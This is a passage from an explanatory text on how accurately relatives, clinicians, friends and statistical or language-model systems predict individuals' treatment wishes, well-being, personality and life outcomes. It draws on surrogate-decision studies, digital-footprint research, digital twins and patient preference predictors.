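In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined the results of 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want a treatment in various imaginary situations, and relatives or other representatives tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Representatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. In a trial that Peter Ditto and colleagues published in 2001, seeing the patient's written instructions or discussing them with the patient did not improve relatives' predictions.

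People seem to misjudge what others want partly because they assume others want what they want. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that relatives' predictions of a patient's treatment wishes were closer to the relatives' own wishes than to the patient's. If Ruth would refuse a ventilator, for example, she may predict that her father would too, although he might accept almost anything for another month at home.

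These results strengthen Mill's argument against interfering families, since even close relatives get about one decision in three wrong. But an official who had never met the patient might do no worse. If 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, an official who always predicts "yes" will be right 70 per cent of the time. This is one reason some researchers have proposed using algorithms to predict what patients would choose.

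These studies measure accuracy against the patient's own stated wish, so the patient cannot be wrong. Relatives' errors therefore show that they do not know what the patient would say, but not that the patient knows what would be good for him. A healthy man who says he could never live on a ventilator is himself forecasting how he would feel. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients more than once. In 17 of 24 studies, more than 70 per cent of preferences about care at the end of life stayed the same. So a fair number of patients would have mispredicted their own later answers, though serious illness may also change what a person values.

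### Life with a disability

Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 American doctors and reported in 2021 that 82 per cent thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. But in a study published in 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54 per cent of those with serious and lasting disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger named this the disability paradox.

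The two figures can both be true. If 80 per cent of people without disabilities would also call their lives good or excellent, the doctors are right that disabled people are worse off on average. A better test is to ask medical staff and disabled people the same question. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff to imagine life after a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 per cent of people with such injuries said they were.

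Emergency staff see these patients at the start and rarely meet them five years later, so they learn little about how such lives turn out. They are also prone to focalism. A nurse who imagines paralysis thinks about not walking, while a man who has been paralysed for years spends much of his day thinking about football, his children and his work. He knows something about his life that her medical training did not teach her. A doctor who expects a patient's life to be miserable may not offer treatment that would prolong it.

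The disabled people may be content partly because they have adapted to having few options, as Nussbaum said of malnourished women. That does not make the staff's forecast right, because the staff were predicting how they themselves would feel if injured, and the injured people were reporting how they did feel. Adaptation is also incomplete. Richard Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain for years before and after they became disabled, and reported in 2007 that their life satisfaction fell considerably and recovered little. Doctors therefore seem to be right that disability usually makes life worse, but staff who imagine being disabled greatly overestimate how much worse.

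People may also misjudge a condition they used to have. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared patients who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with former patients whose surgeons had reversed it. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. The former patients may misremember the experience, or people who got used to a colostomy may have been less eager to have it reversed. Either way, Ruth would do well to ask people who do the new job now as well as people who have left it.

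### Gifts

People routinely choose for each other when they give presents. In 1993 the economist Joel Waldfogel asked Yale students to estimate what their Christmas presents had cost and the most they would have paid for them, leaving sentimental value aside. He estimated that between a tenth and a third of the money was wasted. If an aunt spends £50 on a jumper that Ruth would have paid at most £35 for, the loss is £15. Friends and partners chose best, and aunts, uncles and grandparents worst, as one would expect if local knowledge helps.

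Critics doubted the figures. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway ran a similar survey in 1996, and their respondents valued gifts at more than the price on average. John List and Jason Shogren used a real auction in 1998, which gave people a reason to state honestly the lowest price they would accept for a gift, and also found that gifts were valued above their price. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask about value, as in the experiment with coffee mugs. Leaving out sentimental value also leaves out much of the reason for giving presents. Ruth may treasure a scarf because her father chose it, and the same scarf would not have had that value if she had bought it herself.

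In 2005, Waldfogel made a more useful comparison by asking people to value both gifts and things they had bought for themselves. They valued their own purchases 10 to 18 per cent more per dollar spent than the gifts. This is direct evidence that people choose better for themselves than their friends and families choose for them, at least by their own valuation. But the advantage is modest, and people have much more practice in buying things like clothes and books than in choosing a city.

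### What friends see better

Psychologists can compare self-knowledge with other people's knowledge more precisely when they have an independent test. In a 2010 study by Simine Vazire, 165 students rated their own personalities, and friends and strangers rated them too. Vazire then observed the students' behavior in the laboratory and tested their intelligence and creativity.

Vazire expected the accuracy of judgments about a trait to depend on how easily others can see it and how much people want to believe they have it. The results largely matched this prediction.

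| Trait | Who judged it best |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | The students themselves |
| Talkativeness | The students, their friends and strangers did about equally well |
| Intelligence and creativity | Friends |

People are well placed to judge their own anxiety, because nobody else feels it and most people can admit to it without much shame. Others can easily judge how talkative someone is, because anyone in the room can hear who talks most. Friends can judge a person's intelligence more honestly than the person can, because most people would like to be clever. Vazire averaged the ratings of several friends, which partly cancelled out their individual errors, so a single friend would probably have had less of an advantage.

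Ruth is therefore likely to be the best judge of how anxious she would be in a new city where she knows nobody. Her colleagues may be better judges of whether she could do the new job well, particularly if she is too modest or too proud about her work. If Ruth and her sister disagree, there is reason to trust Ruth about whether she is lonely, but her sister is more likely to be right about whether Ruth has become unpleasant to live with.

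Vazire could check ratings of intelligence against a test, but no comparable test exists for how much someone should value a father's company relative to a career. Friends who judge Ruth's abilities better than she does may therefore be no better than she is at judging what those abilities are worth to her.

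## Predicting personality, mood and life satisfaction from digital footprints

Friends judge some of Ruth's traits better than she does because they have watched how she behaves. Computers can draw on similar evidence from digital footprints, the records people leave by using digital services, such as Facebook Likes, posts or phone logs. If footprints revealed how satisfied people are with their lives, a planner could find out how Ruth was doing without asking her or anyone who knows her.

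### From Likes to a score

The best-known early study used Likes, with which Facebook users show that they approve of a page, a band or a photograph. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 Americans who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality, which offered psychological tests. They proceeded as follows:

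1. They collected people's Likes and test scores. For life satisfaction, they had scores from 2,340 people.
2. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained 1 if the person had that Like and 0 if not.
3. They compressed the table. People who Like one heavy metal band often Like others, so many columns carry overlapping information. A standard mathematical technique replaced the columns with 100 components, each a weighted mixture of Likes, so that 100 numbers now described each person.
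4. They fitted a linear regression, in which the predicted score is a + b₁C₁ + … + b₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The Cs are a person's 100 numbers, and the regression chooses a and the bs to match the test scores as closely as possible.
5. They tested the predictions on people the regression had not used. They split the sample into ten parts, fitted the regression to nine, predicted the scores in the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the tenth.

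Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, describe roughly the usual procedure in this field, though not every study includes the last step, testing the model on new people. Without that test, a model can appear accurate because it has fitted chance patterns in its sample. Panicheva, Mararitsa and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting subjective well-being in a high-risk sample of Russian mental health app users*, mention a study of phone apps that reported a correlation of 0.66 with women's life satisfaction. That study apparently did not test its model on new people, so the figure may be much too high.

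Kosinski and colleagues used people's Facebook Likes to predict their life satisfaction, but the predictions correlated with actual scores at only 0.17. Panicheva and colleagues report that when people took the same life satisfaction test twice, their scores correlated at 0.44. Likes predicted personality better than life satisfaction, with correlations of 0.43 for openness to new experience and 0.40 for extraversion.

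Some of the most useful Likes had no obvious connection with what they predicted. "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88 per cent of the time, although fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had Liked anything explicitly gay. Footprints can reveal what people have not stated. But these men knew their own sexual orientation and could have stated it, so this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The result does not show that a model can capture what people are unable to say.

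### Computers and friends

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Likes with the judgements of people's friends. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. On average, the computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, and their Facebook friends' ratings did so at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a husband or wife. The average user had about 227 Likes.

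These numbers measure agreement with what people say about themselves, so a friend who saw a trait more clearly than the person who had it would count as wrong. In Vazire's study, friends judged students' intelligence more accurately than the students themselves did. The computer also had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the self-descriptions of thousands of other people. It predicted how someone with certain Likes would fill in a questionnaire, while the friends said what they thought of someone they knew.

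Youyou and colleagues partly answered this objection by checking the judgements against other facts about people's lives, such as drug use and physical health. The computer's judgements predicted these better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than people's own personality scores. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a questionnaire. But a score built from Likes may also reflect tastes that go with drug use, such as a taste for certain music, so it could predict drug use better without measuring personality better.

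### What people write

Posts predict a person's life satisfaction better than Likes do. In *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* (2017), Chen, Gong and colleagues analysed 473,169 status updates by 2,612 myPersonality users. They counted positive and negative words, and words on topics such as school achievements, fishing and physical complaints. They fitted a model made of 1,000 decision trees to data from 1,873 of these users and tested it on the other 739. Its predictions correlated with life satisfaction at 0.36.

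This reduced the typical error from 1.37 points to 1.30 on a scale from about 1 to 7. The updates covered three years and could include posts that people wrote after they answered the questionnaire, so the model estimated their satisfaction rather than forecasting it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model did no better partly because people write for an audience. About 80 per cent of the users posted more positive updates than negative ones, and they rarely mentioned their incomes. Posts about chores were more cheerful than average, but in an earlier study, people who reported their feelings while doing chores were less happy than average. Ruth might post a photograph of Sunday lunch with her father, but she probably would not post that she had lain awake listening for the telephone.

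Settanni and colleagues combined the results of many such studies. The average correlation was 0.37 across nine results for psychological well-being and 0.34 across 18 results for personality. The table converts the main correlations into variance explained.

| Prediction | Correlation (r) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction from Likes | 0.17 | 3% |
| Openness from Likes | 0.43 | 18% |
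| Extraversion from Likes | 0.40 | 16% |
| Personality from Likes, larger study | 0.56 | 31% |
| Personality from friends' ratings | 0.49 | 24% |
| Life satisfaction from status updates | 0.36 | 13% |
| Personality, average of 18 results | 0.34 | 12% |
| Psychological well-being, average of 9 results | 0.37 | 14% |

The 13 per cent that years of status updates accounted for is about what Oparina and colleagues got from their short list of basic facts. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed, but it suggests that a planner would learn about as much from a census form as from the posts.

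The two studies of Likes suggest that personality is easier to predict than life satisfaction, but the averages at the bottom of the table do not. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The average for well-being combines life satisfaction with depression, anxiety and stress, which may be easier to detect in what people write. The studies also used different websites and kinds of data. Personality therefore seems easier to predict than life satisfaction from the same data, though the difference may be smaller than the studies of Likes suggest.

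One reason is that personality changes slowly, while satisfaction can fall within a week when a parent becomes ill. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that their model did badly on life satisfaction because moods affect people's answers, whereas Likes build up over a long time. That can't be the whole explanation, since openness scores were hardly more stable than satisfaction scores in their data (retest correlations of 0.50 and 0.44). Likes also express tastes, which are close to what a test of openness measures. Ruth's satisfaction depends more on the health of her father's heart, which her Likes don't show.

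### Mood from phone logs

Mood changes from day to day, so researchers have tried to track it with data that phones record continuously. In 2013, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues presented *MoodScope*, a system that estimates a person's mood from calls, text messages, emails, apps, web browsing and location. For two months, 32 iPhone users in China and the United States reported several times a day how pleasant and how active they felt. A single model for all users estimated a person's average mood for the day to within a set margin of error 66 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for models fitted to each person.

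The gap between 66 and 93 per cent would be good evidence that people show their moods in different ways. Ruth may ring her sister when she feels low, while a colleague may stop ringing anyone. The gap would also mean a model needs a lot of data about each person. After ten days, the personal models were right only 40 per cent of the time, though combining them with other people's data raised their accuracy to 72 per cent.

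Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, tried to repeat the result with Dutch students. They analysed six weeks of data from 27 people, and the models they built from each person's phone data predicted 55 to 76 per cent of the mood scores correctly. Two methods that used no phone data did significantly better. One always guessed the person's average mood, and the other guessed from the person's mood over the previous two days.

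Suppose Ruth's mood stays within half a point of her average on 80 days out of 100. Someone who guesses her average every day will be right on those 80 days and miss every unusually good or bad day. A model that is right on 76 days does worse than that, even though 76 per cent sounds impressive. In a 2017 review of research on monitoring mental well-being, Orianna DeMasi, Konrad Kording and Benjamin Recht found that in about 77 per cent of studies, researchers made comparisons that ignored each person's usual state.

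The Dutch models may have done badly because they had 53 variables for each day but only about 36 days of data from each student. With so many variables, some will match a student's mood by chance and then fail to predict it the next day. Asselbergs and colleagues limited each model to at most eight variables, but some of those could still be chance matches. Their result shows that the 93 per cent is not a reliable guide to what phones can do. It does not prove that phones contain no information about mood, because the models lacked the emails, web histories and locations that the first study had used.

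Phone data are also only moderately useful for predicting personality. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, 2023) combined the available studies and found small to moderate correlations between phone data and personality traits.

### Language models and recent results

Current language models are far more capable than the word counts and decision trees behind most of these figures. Recent evidence suggests that whether they estimate well-being better depends heavily on what information researchers give them.

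Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested whether language models could estimate life satisfaction for 64,000 people in 64 countries. Governments might use such estimates, based on demographic or administrative records, to supplement expensive surveys. The models reproduced some broad patterns, but they were less accurate than traditional statistical models, and their errors were largest for underrepresented people and places. Further experiments suggested that the models relied on associations between words. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such estimates are not valid substitutes for asking people.

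This tests general knowledge rather than footprints. A language model given only Ruth's age, country and income has no information about her promise or her evenings, however capable it is. The result shows that training on much of what people have written about happiness does not make up for the missing local knowledge. The test does not measure how well the same model would do with five years of her messages.

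*Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* comes closer to that. It used reports that office workers wrote as part of their jobs to track changes in each person's happiness over time. The researchers trained the language model BERT at one company and tested it at another. This is a harder test than holding back some people from the same sample, because the model can't rely on one firm's jargon. Following each person over time also prevents the model from doing well just by recognising who is usually cheerful.

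The same paper reports that Kjell and colleagues predicted well-being scores fairly accurately when people answered open questions in their own words. But those people wrote their answers for the study. If Ruth writes a paragraph about how her life is going and a model turns it into a score, she doesn't have to choose a number between 0 and 10, but she still has to judge how her life is going.

Newer methods also need data from many people. Panicheva and colleagues had private messages, social media data and phone records from 372 users of a Russian mental health app, a much richer footprint than Likes. They tried recent neural networks and simpler models, and found that the networks did not work well enough with so few people. Researchers can easily collect millions of messages, but they need people who will both answer a questionnaire and share their messages.

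When researchers test models on new people, the best predictions of life satisfaction correlate with people's answers at a little under 0.4, according to Panicheva and colleagues' 2022 review. A correlation of that size would reduce a typical error of 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale to about 1.8. The recent studies of language models give no good reason to expect a much higher correlation from ordinary footprints. However, most of the evidence comes from old Facebook data and simple models, so 0.4 may not be a permanent limit. Watches and other wearables could add data on sleep and heart rate, which might help predict mood, but their estimates would have to pass the test that the phone models failed.

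### The reliability ceiling

Some of the shortfall comes from measurement error in the questionnaires, which no record of Ruth's life will predict. If all the disagreement between test and retest is measurement error, the retest correlation of 0.44 means that only 44 per cent of the variance in scores is stable. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would correlate with the scores at the square root of 0.44, or 0.66. On that assumption, Likes accounted for 3 per cent of the variance out of a possible 44 per cent.

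However, scores also change because people's lives change. Chen and colleagues report that life satisfaction has a retest correlation of 0.84 over two months and 0.54 over four years. Panicheva and colleagues attribute most of that drop to real changes in people's circumstances, which a model with up-to-date records could in principle follow. The two-month figure is therefore the fairer basis for a ceiling on models that estimate present satisfaction. It allows a correlation of up to 0.92, or 84 per cent of the variance. Chen and colleagues' model explained 13 per cent. Models based on digital footprints also fall far short of the 59 per cent that Oparina and colleagues took as their ceiling.

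A poor questionnaire can also make a model look better than it is. Kosinski and colleagues noted that their correlation for openness, 0.43, was close to the test's retest correlation of 0.50, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test. That is fair for their test, which used 20 questions to measure five traits, but a longer test would have been harder to match.

### The person's answer as the standard

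In all these studies, researchers judged the model by comparing its predictions with what people said about themselves. If a model predicts 4 for Ruth and she answers 7, the researchers count the difference as the model's error. Perhaps Ruth won't admit how she feels, and the prediction is more accurate than her answer. Researchers could only show this with a test of her well-being that did not depend on what she says. Youyou and colleagues had such tests for some consequences of personality, but nobody has one for how well a life is going overall.

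Chen and colleagues' data include a partial check against symptoms of depression, which 386 people had also reported. Higher life satisfaction went with fewer symptoms, with a correlation of −0.27 for people's own ratings of satisfaction and −0.23 for the model's estimates. The estimates were almost as closely related to depression as the ratings were, but both correlations are weak, and the depression scores were also self-reports.

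If a planner only wants to know how satisfied Ruth is, asking her is much more accurate than using the model. With a retest correlation of 0.84, one questionnaire should correlate with her stable level of satisfaction at about 0.92. The model's estimate would correlate with it at about 0.39, which is 0.36 divided by 0.92. This calculation treats moods as random noise that the model cannot predict, but changing that assumption would still leave a large gap.

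Weak predictions can still be useful when a planner deals with large numbers of people. Suppose a health service wants to telephone the least satisfied tenth of a town and chooses whom to call using a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with life satisfaction. If the scores follow bell curves, about 25 in every 100 people it calls will belong to that tenth, compared with 10 if it calls at random. That improvement is useful if the call only offers help, since the other 75 lose a few minutes, but the model would be a very poor basis for deciding anything on a person's behalf.

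A group's average well-being is easier to estimate than one person's, because errors in the estimates for different people partly cancel out. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* cites research in which people's online language predicted how well-being differed between places and changed over time. A ministry might learn from such data that Ruth's town had become less happy since the hospital closed, but it could still know almost nothing about Ruth herself.

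### Predictions and causes

Even a perfect estimate of Ruth's current satisfaction would not tell her whether to take the job, because she needs to compare how her life would go if she moved with how it would go if she stayed. Settanni and colleagues say that this kind of research is about association, not causation. A feature can help a model predict something whatever the reason for the connection between them. Facebook Likes for curly fries, for example, helped predict intelligence, although eating curly fries does not make people more intelligent.

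This mistake is easier to make with features that sound like good advice. Skiing was among the topics that helped Chen and colleagues' model. Suppose that people who write about skiing are more satisfied than average. Skiing may be good for them, but they may also have better health or more money, which they seldom mention in their posts. Cheerful people may also be more likely to go skiing. All these explanations support the same prediction, but only the first gives Ruth a reason to take up skiing. As with her visits to her father, more data of the same kind would make the estimate of the association more precise without explaining it.

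Moving house raises the same problem. Panicheva and colleagues cite research in which people with rising life satisfaction were later more likely to marry and have children, and less likely to lose their jobs or move. Satisfaction may therefore affect what people do as well as result from it. If a model linked recent moves to lower satisfaction, one reason could be that unhappy people are more likely to move. In that case, an adviser who used the model to warn Ruth against moving would be mistaking a cause of moving for an effect.

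To find causes, researchers have to change something or find a case where chance changed it, as Levitt did with his coin. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, this slightly improved the users' reported well-being. The researchers measured well-being by asking people how they felt, so they didn't need a model to predict happiness from Likes.

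We can't tell from an average effect what leaving Facebook would do for a particular person, who might lose touch with her only friends. Her digital footprint could help if it tracked her mood accurately enough before and after a change. Ruth could then live in the other city for some months and compare the records from before and after the move. At present she would learn more by rating each day in a diary, and she would still have to judge how much of the difference was due to the city and how much to her father's health.

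## Predicting a single person's choices and life course

Likes and phone logs are by-products of other activities, so they may understate how much a model could learn about someone. Researchers have also given models fuller information, including long interviews, hundreds of survey answers and years of official records. To see what this adds, they have to compare the results with those of a model given only a person's group, for example that Ruth is a 46-year-old bookkeeper in a small town. If the fuller information doesn't improve the predictions, the model has learned nothing about Ruth beyond what is typical of people like her.

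### Digital twins built from interviews

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Participants each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their childhood, work, family and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 each participant's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and asked it to predict that participant's other answers. The researchers left out survey questions that nearly repeated something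 in the interview.

When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. A model can hardly be expected to match answers that people might change within two weeks, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1 on this measure, called normalised accuracy, means that the twin matches people's answers as well as they match their own. The table divides average accuracy by average consistency, which may differ slightly from the average of each person's ratio.

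| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Age, sex, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

A normalised accuracy of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the same answer already scores 0.75. The most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, so it is more informative to measure how much of the gap from there to 79.5 per cent a twin closes. Demographic facts close about a twentieth of it, and the interview and survey together close two thirds. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a good deal about an individual that it could not learn from the person's group.

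A twin can score above 1. Suppose Ruth, asked whether most people can be trusted, would say "yes" on four days out of five. Her answers on two random days would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicted "yes" would be right 80 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 1.18. A twin that scores close to 1 may therefore still miss some of what is stable about a person.

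The interviews did not help predict people's choices in the games, in which they decided, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This matters for tacit knowledge because an interview records only what people can put into words. Ruth might describe herself as generous, but an interviewer would still not know how much money she would give up for her father.

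### Why correlation is more telling than accuracy

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, finances and background, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as what people thought of hiring by algorithm and whether they would share false news.

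To measure accuracy, they took the distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, and subtracted it from 1. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own.

| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
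|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of facts about a person improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy can be high even when a model has learned nothing about the individual. A model given no personal information scored 0.734, because a sensible guess at what people usually say is rarely far off.

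Correlation measures how well a model predicts the differences between people. Suppose Ruth rates her lack of control over her life at 4 out of 7, and a colleague with the same demographic profile rates his at 2. A twin based on demographics predicts 3 for both. Twins based on fuller data predict 5 for Ruth and 3 for her colleague. Every prediction is off by one point, so the two methods are equally accurate, but only the second predicts that Ruth feels less in control than her colleague. For one real outcome of this kind, adding personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

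By this measure, personal data helped, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance, compared with 2 per cent for demographics. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that are the same for everyone. If the twins put everybody's loneliness two points too high, the correlation could be perfect and an adviser would still be wrong about how lonely Ruth is.

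Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the models, since Park and colleagues used a newer one. But Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232. A more likely reason is how closely the questions matched the information the twins were given. When a twin in the first study predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, its data included that person's view of sex between young teenagers. The second study tested the twins on subjects that the 500 questions had barely touched. Ruth's decision about the job is more like those new subjects, because she has never faced anything similar.

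The results in Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) fit this explanation. They used data from a German household panel to build twins of 500 people, who had each been asked more than 900 questions in a single year. The twins predicted answers to 183 other panel questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, not much higher than in the funhouse study, but the best correlation was 0.59. Household surveys contain many related questions about work, money and family, so one answer often helps predict another. Adding more answers helped less and less, and the most informative three quarters of the answers provided most of the benefit.

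Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap between accuracy and correlation. Across 17 tasks, average accuracy ranged from 68 to 72 per cent depending on the model, but most correlations for single questions were below 0.3, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations were much higher when calculated across one person's answers to several questions. That test is less demanding because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, and a twin can reproduce this pattern without information about the particular person. The twins' answers to a personality test also didn't relate to the underlying traits in quite the same way as people's answers, so a twin's score for anxiety may not mean the same as a person's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study that predicted personality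 from people's writing, likewise warns that a low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured an individual.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Predictions about one person are most useful when nobody can ask that person. Relatives who have to say what an unconscious patient would want are wrong about one time in three, so some bioethicists have proposed using statistics to help them. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* put forward an early version in 2007. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in 2014 as the patient preference predictor, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes roughly as follows:

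1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imaginary situations.
2. A statistical model learns how people's treatment wishes vary with their other answers.
3. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors enter his characteristics, and the model estimates how likely he is to want a given treatment.

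If the model predicted that 90 per cent of people like Ruth's father would want a ventilator, Ruth and her sister could take that into account and still make the decision themselves. Critics object that such a prediction treats him as a member of a group. He may have reasons that most men of his age and background don't share, and the critics think respecting him requires basing the decision on those reasons.

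In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material about the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The paper also suggested having people make a series of choices between imaginary options while they are well, which might reveal values they could not consciously report. A model could then learn how Ruth's father weighs time at home against a longer life, even if he could never have put this into words.

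*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the first test of a machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the sort of information found in medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, and the most accurate was right 70.6 per cent of the time.

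This shows that a model can predict a patient's wishes better than a husband or wife without knowing anything very personal, since even the demographic model did so. It is weaker evidence that the model understands individuals, because predicting the most common wish for everyone might do almost as well. The test also did not use a language model trained on patients' own writing. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports the developers' own figure of 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype of such a system. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

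Such predictions are hard to check. A patient who dies cannot say whether the doctors did what he wanted, and one who recovers may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still say what they want, and where possible on people who are close to losing that ability. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that even a predictor that passes such tests might fail to predict what the same people will want once they are ill.

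### Children's lives at fifteen

Preferences are only part of what Ruth needs to know, because how the move turns out will also depend on events. The best-known test of whether researchers can predict such events is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used an American study of more than 4,000 families with a child born around 2000. Interviewers had visited the families repeatedly from the child's birth to age nine and collected nearly 13,000 variables. The organisers gave researchers all these data, along with the results at age fifteen for some of the families, and asked them to predict the results for the rest.

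The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family lacked necessities such as food or medical care, whether it had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. 160 teams sent in predictions, many using machine learning. The best models accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average for every family, this reduces the typical error by about a tenth for grades and hardship, and by less than 3 per cent for the rest.

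The organisers also tried a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually the same outcome at age nine, or a similar measure. The best of the complex models did only slightly better. Thousands of further facts about a family therefore added little to predictions based on the mother's demographic group and how the family had been doing six years earlier.

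Ian Lundberg and colleagues later tried to find out why, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They interviewed 40 of the families at length, including some whose children had done much better or worse at school than the models predicted. They found that some errors came from important events after the child was nine, when the data ended. The survey had also left out some earlier facts and measured others badly, and the models had too few families to learn from. For example, a survey might record that a boy's father lives at home but not that the father helps him with his homework every evening, and no survey at age nine could record that the father will die two years later.

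People interviewed after the fact can nearly always find an explanation for how a child turned out. A mother may say that a kind teacher made the difference, though many children with kind teachers do badly. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which facts the data lacked than of how much those facts would have improved the predictions.

### Danish registers

Denmark's official registers covered about six million people, so they avoid the problem of having too few people. In a study published in December 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues used register data on events between 2008 and 2015 to train life2vec, a model that treats a person's life as a language model treats a text. Each event, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, acts as a word in a long sequence.

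The researchers then used the model to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years. In a test group in which about half had died, it was right 78 per cent of the time, which was better than simpler methods. But most people of that age do not die within four years. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 do, and that the model is right about 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who live. It would pick out 156 of the 200, but also 2,156 people who survive, so only about 7 per cent of those it picked out would die. That is over three times the average risk, but a person could learn very little from the prediction about whether he will die in that time.

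Life2vec also predicted people's answers to questions about how outgoing they were, but only weakly. Registers record that Ruth has lived near her father for years, but not whether she likes being there. Death is unusually easy to predict from official records because it often follows illness, which hospitals record carefully.

### Predicting who will like whom

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tried to predict romantic attraction, which is closer to what Ruth needs to know. About 350 students answered questions about more than 100 of their own traits and partner preferences. They then went on a series of four-minute speed dates, and after each one they rated how attracted they were to the other person.

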